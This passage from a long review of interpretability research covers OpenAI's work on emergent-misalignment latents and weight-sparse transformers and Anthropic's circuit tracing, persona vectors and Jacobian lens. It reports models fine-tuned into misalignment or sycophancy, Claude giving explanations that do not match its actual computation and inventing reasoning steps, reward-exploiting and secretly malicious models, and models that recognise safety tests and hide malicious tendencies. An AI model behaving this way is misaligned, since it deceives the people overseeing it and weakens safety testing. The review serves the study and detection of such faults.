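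It is also unclear how much the autoencoder was needed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Soligo and colleagues found a direction with a similar effect at about the same time by a much simpler method, subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. But that method needs examples of both kinds of answer, and it doesn't explain what the direction represents. The autoencoder gave the OpenAI researchers latents that they could interpret by reading the text that activated them, and they reported making faster progress with it than with simpler tools.

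The misaligned models were easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples per step. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from one ambiguous case. (The paper gives 35 steps and OpenAI's summary gives 30, but only 30 steps would total 120 examples.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. On a wider range of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The repair is ordinary training and doesn't use interpretability. The autoencoder contributed an explanation of the misalignment and a possible way to detect it.

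In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Dupré la Tour examined the other end of the ranking, turning back up each of the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after bad-advice training. Turning up any one of several latents made the misaligned models behave well again. The most effective was the one whose activation had fallen furthest, which brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model without making more than 1% of answers incoherent. It activates on explanatory web text that sounds somewhat like ChatGPT, and especially on the marker that opens each assistant reply, so he called it the "assistant persona" latent.

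But turning these latents down in a healthy model often had little effect. Dupré la Tour concluded that the toxic latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it. If so, a monitor that tracked only toxic features would miss the loss of that protection.

### Training a model that is easier to read

A sparse autoencoder converts a network's activations into features that are easier to interpret, without changing the network. But a circuit built from those features may partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead tried to train networks that are easier to interpret directly.

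In an ordinary (dense) network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Gao and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step they applied

$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{TopK}(W + \Delta W)$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $\Delta W$ is the usual training update. TopK works much as it did on the latents of Gao's 2024 autoencoder, except that it keeps the entries furthest from zero, so large negative weights survive too. If $k$ is 2, the weights (0.9, −0.1, 0.3, −1.2) become (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2). The training starts with all the weights in use and lowers $k$ gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 survives.

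The idea is that a neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across hundreds of others. A sparse model can also be much wider than a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights, which leaves room for more concepts to have their own neurons.

To test whether the models were really easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible continuations. One was the choice between single and double quotation marks. In another, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They gave every node (a neuron, or one channel that a layer reads or writes) an on-off switch and trained the switches to minimise

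$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda k$$

where $k$ is now the number of nodes left on and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. Nodes that are off stay frozen at their average activation. A switch has no slope for training to follow, the same problem that Google DeepMind met with the thresholds in JumpReLU, and the solution was also similar: an approximate signal in place of the true one.

The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given target loss, circuits from the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from a dense model that predicted Python equally well. When the researchers deleted only a circuit's few nodes from the sparse model, the model did badly on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

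### A complete circuit with nine connections

The quotation-mark circuit is the clearest success. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for Gao and colleagues to draw all of them.

Its two early signals each come from a single neuron in the first layer. The quote detector is positive for either kind of quotation mark, while the type classifier is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head does the copying ten layers later. It uses the quote detector's signal to score each earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the type classifier's signal across those tokens.

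Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector has strength 4 on a quotation mark and that the model has read four tokens:

| Token | Detector (score) | Type (content) | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 1.7% |
| opening double quote | 4 | +1 | 94.8% |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 1.7% |
| there | 0 | 0 | 1.7% |

Each share is $e^{\text{score}}$ divided by the total, so the quotation mark gets 54.6 out of 57.6. The head's output is 0.948 × (+1), or about +0.95, and the model closes the string with a double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the output would have been about −0.95. With 50 other tokens instead of three, the output would fall to about +0.52. The circuit still works on long strings because the answer depends only on the sign, which stays positive.

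A second circuit closes flat lists with one square bracket and nested lists with two. It depends on the size of a signal as well as its sign, so it can fail on long nested lists. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Suppose that a flat list contains one opening bracket and a nested list two, and that the cut-off is 0.15. In ten tokens, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2, so the model closes both lists correctly. But in a nested list of 20 tokens the average is only 0.1, so the model should wrongly close it with one bracket.

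Gao and colleagues found this when they made the lists longer. They also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment before it. Similarly capable dense models made the long-list mistake too, although the researchers had found it by studying a sparse one. Sharkey and colleagues judge how well a network is understood by whether its behaviour on new inputs can be predicted. By that standard, these results are stronger evidence than the small size of the circuits, because even a simple circuit diagram could be wrong, and a wrong one would be unlikely to predict such a specific mistake.

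### How far this is from a frontier model

Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even these quickly became complicated. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which the circuit uses. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the smaller parts that the researchers left out of their explanation add another 1,217. They only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. Some nodes also serve other functions elsewhere in Python code, so the models still contain some superposition.

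The larger obstacle is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never be nearly as efficient as dense ones, and they rule out building a frontier model this way. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They aimed to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and hoped that similar circuits would recur in larger dense models. According to an MIT Technology Review article quoted on the blog mishka-discord, Gao thought a fully interpretable GPT-3 might be possible "within a few years", but a mathematician named Grigsby doubted that the technique would scale to models with harder and more varied tasks.

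Daniel Kokotajlo raised a related problem in a comment on leogao's forum post about the paper (2025). He wrote that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues also expected circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, even on optimistic assumptions, and wrote that people might need automated tools to make sense of them.

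One way around this inefficiency is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that convert activations between the two before every attention and MLP step. The training loss penalizes conversion errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other. With $L$ steps there are $2^L$ ways to mix the two models, so the researchers trained only on hybrids that switch once.

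They then found the channel for quotation type in a four-layer sparse model, changed its value from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The models are small and the tasks easy, but the method could let researchers study one important behaviour in a large model, such as deception, without explaining everything else in it.

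### One latent behind two kinds of bad answer

In December 2025, OpenAI opened a blog for alignment research. A member of its alignment team wrote in *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* that much of the company's safety research had no place to be published, because it was often too short or informal for the main website. Some earlier interpretability work may therefore have gone unpublished.

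One of the first posts, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, 2025), again used an autoencoder and aimed to fix two weaknesses of model diffing. Model diffing needs two closely related models, and it selects the latents whose activation changed most, which aren't necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour.

The direct way to find a cause is to remove one latent's direction and measure how much less likely the bad answer becomes. If $L$ is the model's loss on that answer, which rises as the answer becomes less probable, the effect of latent $i$ at token $t$ is

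$$\text{effect}_{i,t} = L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{normal}}$$

Here $L_{\text{normal}}$ is the loss with the activations unchanged, and $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss after the researchers set the activation along the latent's direction to its average over many prompts. But each latent needs its own run of the model, and the autoencoder has about 2 million latents.

Dupré la Tour and Mossing therefore used a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near its current value. A single backward pass, the calculation that normally tells training how to adjust a network, gives the slope $g_t$ of the loss with respect to all the activations at once. The estimate for each latent is then simple arithmetic:

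$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the latent's direction. Suppose the activation along a latent's direction is 2, its average is 0.5, and the slope is −0.3. The estimate is −(−0.3) × 1.5 = 0.45, so removing the latent should raise the loss by 0.45. If $L$ is the total loss on the answer, that makes the answer about a third less likely. A latent scores highly only if it makes the answer more likely and is unusually active on the prompt. The estimate fails when the slope changes a lot between the two values. For instance, it is close to zero on a flat stretch of the curve, even if the loss climbs steeply a little further on.

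To isolate the bad behaviour, the researchers sampled one bad and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, then subtracted the acceptable answer's attribution from the bad answer's. They averaged the differences over many pairs and kept the 100 latents with the highest averages. They then tested these latents by steering, so the final evidence didn't depend on the attribution approximation.

The first case study used 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. Many of the top latents were close to words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan". The second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both studies, the 100 latents chosen by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 chosen by model diffing, and had a larger average effect. Dupré la Tour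 and Mossing weren't surprised, since attribution is designed to find causes.

The researchers were surprised that the same latent ranked first in both studies. It responds to heated political argument, and words close to it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", so they called it the "provocative" latent. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. The steering results show that the latent can cause both problems. The attribution scores are less direct evidence that it contributed to the original bad answers. Both studies started from a behaviour the researchers already knew about, so the method is better suited to diagnosing a known fault than to discovering a new one.

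### Little new work in 2026

Searches of the web and preprint archives on 5 December 2026 found no OpenAI interpretability paper or post newer than December 2025, apart from its work with researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The searches didn't cover OpenAI's full list of news posts, so they may have missed some work. On 24 November 2026, the front page of the alignment blog featured a method for selecting safety-test data and *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, neither of which is interpretability research.

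ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, listed *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* for 2026, but this is the same paper from November 2025. Another ICML entry, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, is probably not an OpenAI sequel, though it looks like one. Its abstract opens almost word for word like that of *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, neither of whom wrote any of the OpenAI papers described here.

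Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, working outside OpenAI, tested whether single weights have a meaning across all of a model's training text, not just on one task. They studied a sparse model whose weights OpenAI had published, along with other sparse and dense models, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had such a meaning. Researchers can also explore an OpenAI sparse model on Neuronpedia's *circuitgpt-python* page, which lists the release date as February 2026.

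In November 2025 OpenAI named extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one of two ways forward, and others have also worked on the problem. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), by Chuanhao Yan and colleagues, none of whom worked on the OpenAI paper, attempts this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, another ICML 2026 paper, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the ordinary MLP neurons of dense models give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits. If that result holds up, researchers may be able to find small circuits without training a sparse model.

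OpenAI's team had meanwhile lost its leader. Mossing, who co-authored both long papers and the attribution post, described himself as OpenAI's head of interpretability in *Dan Mossing*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. By 7 May 2026 he was at Anthropic, where he co-authored *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

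## What has Anthropic's circuit-tracing programme produced?

Anthropic has mostly tried to explain models that its customers already use, whereas OpenAI's sparse-circuits work starts by training a new, small model that is easier to interpret. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time, takes to get from a prompt to the next word. The results are among the most detailed published accounts of how a commercial language model computes its answers, but they cover short prompts, and the researchers openly acknowledged how often the method fails.

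Anthropic's team laid the groundwork for circuit tracing over several months. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the team's feed, lists an October 2024 note on crosscoders, which find features that stay consistent across a model's layers, and two notes on model diffing by February 2025. Two long papers followed on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

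### A substitute with readable parts

A sparse autoencoder can find features at two layers, but it doesn't show how the first set produces the second. The main obstacle is the MLP, the part of each layer that processes information within one token. Any effect one feature has on another passes through many MLP neurons, which are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts.

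Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with something more readable. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs using sparse features. An autoencoder reproduces its own input, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. The features at layer $\ell$ have activations

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

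where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer and JumpReLU is the thresholding function that Google DeepMind used in Gemma Scope. The predicted MLP output is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum makes the transcoder "cross-layer". Each feature reads from one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty on active features:

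$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features. Raising the quantity in brackets from 2 to 4 increases a feature's penalty by less than 4%, so there is little pressure to shrink strong features. OpenAI's TopK design removed that pressure.

Letting features write to several layers shortens the explanations. Models often repeat a concept layer after layer, strengthening it each time. When a model was prompted for the country that goes with Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. Paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the single-layer ones.

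The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, and the largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million. When the 10-million-feature transcoder replaced all of the research model's MLPs, the model's top next-token prediction stayed the same in 50% of cases. The researchers tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest tokens didn't inflate the figure. The Haiku transcoder was less accurate, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with about 11.5% for the research model's, even though it used more features per token (235 on average, compared with 88).

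### From the substitute to a graph

Because the substitute agrees with the original model only half the time, it is unreliable for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They run the original model, measure the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's, and add it back as a constant called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each attention head draws on each earlier token, and the factors that rescale activations between steps. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two use the same mechanism.

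Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route from the directions that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads. The incoming effects add up to the target's input before its threshold. An attribution graph is the resulting diagram, with features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs as its nodes and these effects as its edges.

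Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature that makes the model say "Austin" has four inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| say a capital | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Dallas | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| error node | | | 0.5 | 12.5% |

Dallas looks unimportant here, but it may also be the reason that the Texas feature is active. If Dallas supplies 80% of the input to Texas, its total influence on "Austin" is 7.5% + 50% × 80%, or 47.5%. Ameisen and colleagues do this calculation for the whole graph at once. They take the absolute sizes of the effects, scale each node's inputs so that they add up to 1, put the shares in a matrix $A$, and compute

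$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct effects, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on.

The researchers need this ranking because even a short prompt can produce a raw graph with millions of edges. Removing the nodes and edges with little influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain, so the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes".

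The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the substitute. To test it, the researchers change the activation of a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the output, because the intervention holds part of the network fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on intermediate features.

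### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", with 98% probability. It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or worked out first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The labels in the graph simplify what the features respond to. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the "Texas" group consists of features for various Texas-related contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. The "capital" group includes a feature that responds to words for a capital city in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. One feature in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas, and the researchers included it because it makes "Austin" more likely.

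The grouped graph has two main branches. In one, the Dallas features, and to a lesser extent the "state" features, activate the Texas group. In the other, the "capital" features activate a group that makes the model name a capital. Both branches promote "Austin", directly and through the "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also activate the "say Austin" features without going through the Texas group. The model seems to use two-step reasoning and something closer to a memorised association at the same time.

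To test the first branch, Lindsey and colleagues set the Dallas features to minus twice their normal activation. The Texas features became inactive, while the "say a capital" features barely changed. The model then named other state capitals, choosing Albany and Sacramento about a third of the time each. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model no longer answered with capitals.

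Swapping features between prompts gave better evidence. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but required a stronger intervention. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before measuring any of these effects, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results.

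### A rhyme chosen in advance

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude can choose a rhyme before it starts writing the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude answered with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, since it writes one word at a time.

Important parts of the circuit for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The rabbit features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons, which suggests Claude was writing towards the ending it had selected. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

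Anthropic's researchers repeated the experiment on a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word. The new line ended in that word 70% of the time. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the second line became "who tried to be helpful and green." In the carrot poem, changing these features had an effect only at the line break.

This is good evidence that the model can plan a few words ahead, but not that it always does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may have been improvising.

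### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is convenient to study because researchers can test a feature on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues recorded how features respond to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which fully describes each feature's behaviour on this task.

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

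The second calculation depends on what the researchers call lookup-table features, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A short argument shows why the model needs this step. A feature that receives the two numbers separately has an input of the form $f(x) + g(y)$, and is active when the total is positive. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Then

$$[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)] > 0$$

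so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the model has to recognise particular combinations first.

The interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though both numbers had ended in 9. But suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

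The same lookup feature was also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication. The journal first appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1, but the graph contained the same parallel calculations as before. A model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but learns to do arithmetic in a different way, so its explanation needn't match its method. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a model's account of its own reasoning. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes another case, in which Claude claimed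 to have calculated the cosine of a large number but the researchers found no sign that it had. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and invented intermediate steps that led to it.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they write that even in these cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Anthropic estimated that each prompt took a few hours of effort, for prompts of a few dozen words, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers.

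The method's most serious gap is that it freezes attention patterns, so a graph shows which information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that an attention head found that word because it came after "Aunt". Earlier methods had already explained this behaviour in small models, and the researchers concede that their method could count as a step backwards here. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the label of the correct option, but didn't show how the model knew which option was correct.

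Circuit tracing fails in a different way on unusual prompts. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Safety researchers are likely to care about this kind of prompt.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. In Claude, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off, so Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about the invented "Michael Batkin". When the researchers forced the "known answer" features on, Claude said that Batkin plays chess. They discovered the mechanism by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names, because a single graph would not show the suppressed features.

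Lindsey and colleagues cautioned that failing to find a problem in a model with this method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

### Does the substitute use the same mechanism?

The main outside criticism is that a transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs through different intermediate steps. GreaterWrong lists a February 2026 post whose title claims that cross-layer transcoders "are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits". The incentive comes from the training objective, which penalises every active feature. If a model computes something in two stages at different layers, the transcoder can reduce the penalty by using one early feature that writes the results of both stages, which removes the second stage from the graph.

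Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged this danger from the start, and illustrated it with the same Copenhagen prompt that showed the advantage of their design. With ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, so if it occurs in the real model, the graph's shorter explanation is wrong.

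Anthropic's researchers test each mechanism by intervening on the original model. Across many pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first, so the graphs are useful guides. But the substitute model and the original respond differently to the same change, and the gap grows quickly over later layers. The case studies also intervene on whole groups of features at once, usually at the layer where the effect is largest, so they confirm the broad outline of a circuit much better than its details. Anthropic published its own study of the problem, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, in August 2025, six months before the post on unfaithful circuits.

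Other doubts concern the labels. On the Alignment Forum, one reader said the work came closer than any before it to explaining a model's actual computations, but another was troubled by tests of the features' written explanations. Claude had to match texts to features using those explanations, and it was wrong about 10% of the time. The reader allowed that some of the errors were probably Claude's, and that a circuit might be useful even with imprecise labels. Ameisen and colleagues agree that imperfect labels are enough to find structure, but they mislabelled a feature themselves when studying addition. Judging only from example texts, they thought the feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". They caught the error because they could test every sum, but nobody can test a feature related to refusals or deception as exhaustively.

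Arora and colleagues traced circuits through ordinary MLP neurons, which raises the question of whether the compute-intensive transcoder is necessary. In Anthropic's own comparisons, cross-layer features clearly outperformed raw neurons, but Ameisen and colleagues say that neurons can still give useful results and that better methods than theirs will probably appear.

### Tools for outsiders and work on attention

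In May 2025 Anthropic released open-source tools that let anyone draw attribution graphs for open-weight models, with a viewer on Neuronpedia. This partly compensated for outsiders being unable to inspect Claude. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applied the method to a task that earlier researchers had partly explained in GPT-2. The model reads that an event began in, say, 1732 and has to predict a later year in the same century.

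In July 2025, Anthropic addressed the worst omission of its March 2025 work, which did not explain attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* explains these patterns in terms of features and adds the result to attribution graphs, which makes the graphs more complicated. The score that sets how much one token attends to another depends on both tokens, so an explanation has to consider pairs of features. With about 100 active features on each token, a single pair of tokens has 10,000 pairs of features to examine, and the attention computation may be spread over several heads.

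### A turn from circuits to internal states

Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers increasingly studied which concepts a model represents and whether it can report them, rather than how each step of its computation leads to the next.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is an early example. The researchers prompted open-weight models to display a trait, such as malice or flattery, and then to avoid it. They subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first to get a direction for the trait, which they could use to steer the model or detect changes in its character during training. The method requires no transcoder or graph, and resembles the simple subtraction that Soligo and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment.

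*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* followed in October 2025. Researchers inserted a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time. This shows that some self-reports depend on internal states, but they are far too unreliable to trust.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a paper showing that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotion concepts and that these influence its outputs. A paper in May described natural language autoencoders, a method that trains Claude to translate its activations into ordinary language.

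### The Jacobian lens

The largest of the new projects is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026). It tests whether a language model has a small set of internal representations that it can report, control and reason with, separate from the bulk of its automatic processing. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes.

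To find such representations, the researchers measured which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. The average runs over token positions and 1,000 prompts, so that a direction counts only if it tends to make the model say a word in general, and not because one prompt happened to ask for it. To read an activation, the researchers apply

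$$\text{lens}(h_{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_{\ell}h_{\ell})\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the model's usual conversion from activations to word scores. The result is a ranked list of words. In effect, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with one averaged linear step. An attribution graph also uses linear effects, but on a single prompt and between individual features, so it can describe a sequence of steps where the lens gives only the concepts present at each point.

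When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but at intermediate layers the lens returned words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", and "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed. Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that such small combinations can produce. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. This result is stronger evidence than the word lists because it shows that the model uses these representations.

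The lens also returned words related to models' known faults, such as "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the system grading it, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. In some safety tests it returned "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those representations, previously hidden malicious tendencies sometimes appeared, so passing a test is much weaker evidence of safety if the model passes partly because it recognises the test.

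The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, though an extension covers some longer phrases, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. Before publication, Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory. The two say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

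Circuit tracing is therefore probably no longer Anthropic's main line of interpretability research, though work on it continues. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a study of whether a feature's connections to later features predict how well it will steer the model, and the June edition has new work on sparse autoencoders. These are short notes, which the team asks readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone and thought it quite likely that significantly different methods would follow. The change of direction fits that forecast. It doesn't look like a retreat, since the new methods apply to larger models and bear more directly on safety, but explaining whole computations step by step is now less of a priority.

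### Amodei's target for 2027

In April 2025, a month after the circuit papers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that a true "MRI for AI", a scan that would diagnose a wide range of faults even in very advanced models, would exist within five to ten years. He thought extremely capable AI might arrive before then, as early as 2026 or 2027, and urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability.

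The 2027 goal is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can calculate the share detected. Researchers instead plant a fault and see whether auditors can find it. Amodei described one such exercise in which several teams found the fault, some with the help of interpretability tools. The 2026 results on the two misaligned models also come from models that researchers had made faulty on purpose. They show that the tools can detect some serious problems, but planted faults are probably easier to find than unplanned ones.

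Anthropic doesn't seem to have said publicly how close it is to the target. On the published evidence, it is well short of detecting "most" problems "reliably". The circuit method gave insight on a quarter of prompts. Its successors have done better on safety questions, but they have no published detection rate for problems that arise naturally. As worded, the goal could be due at the start or the end of 2027, and Anthropic would need to improve very quickly to meet even the later date.

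## Why did Google DeepMind give sparse autoencoders lower priority, and what replaced them?

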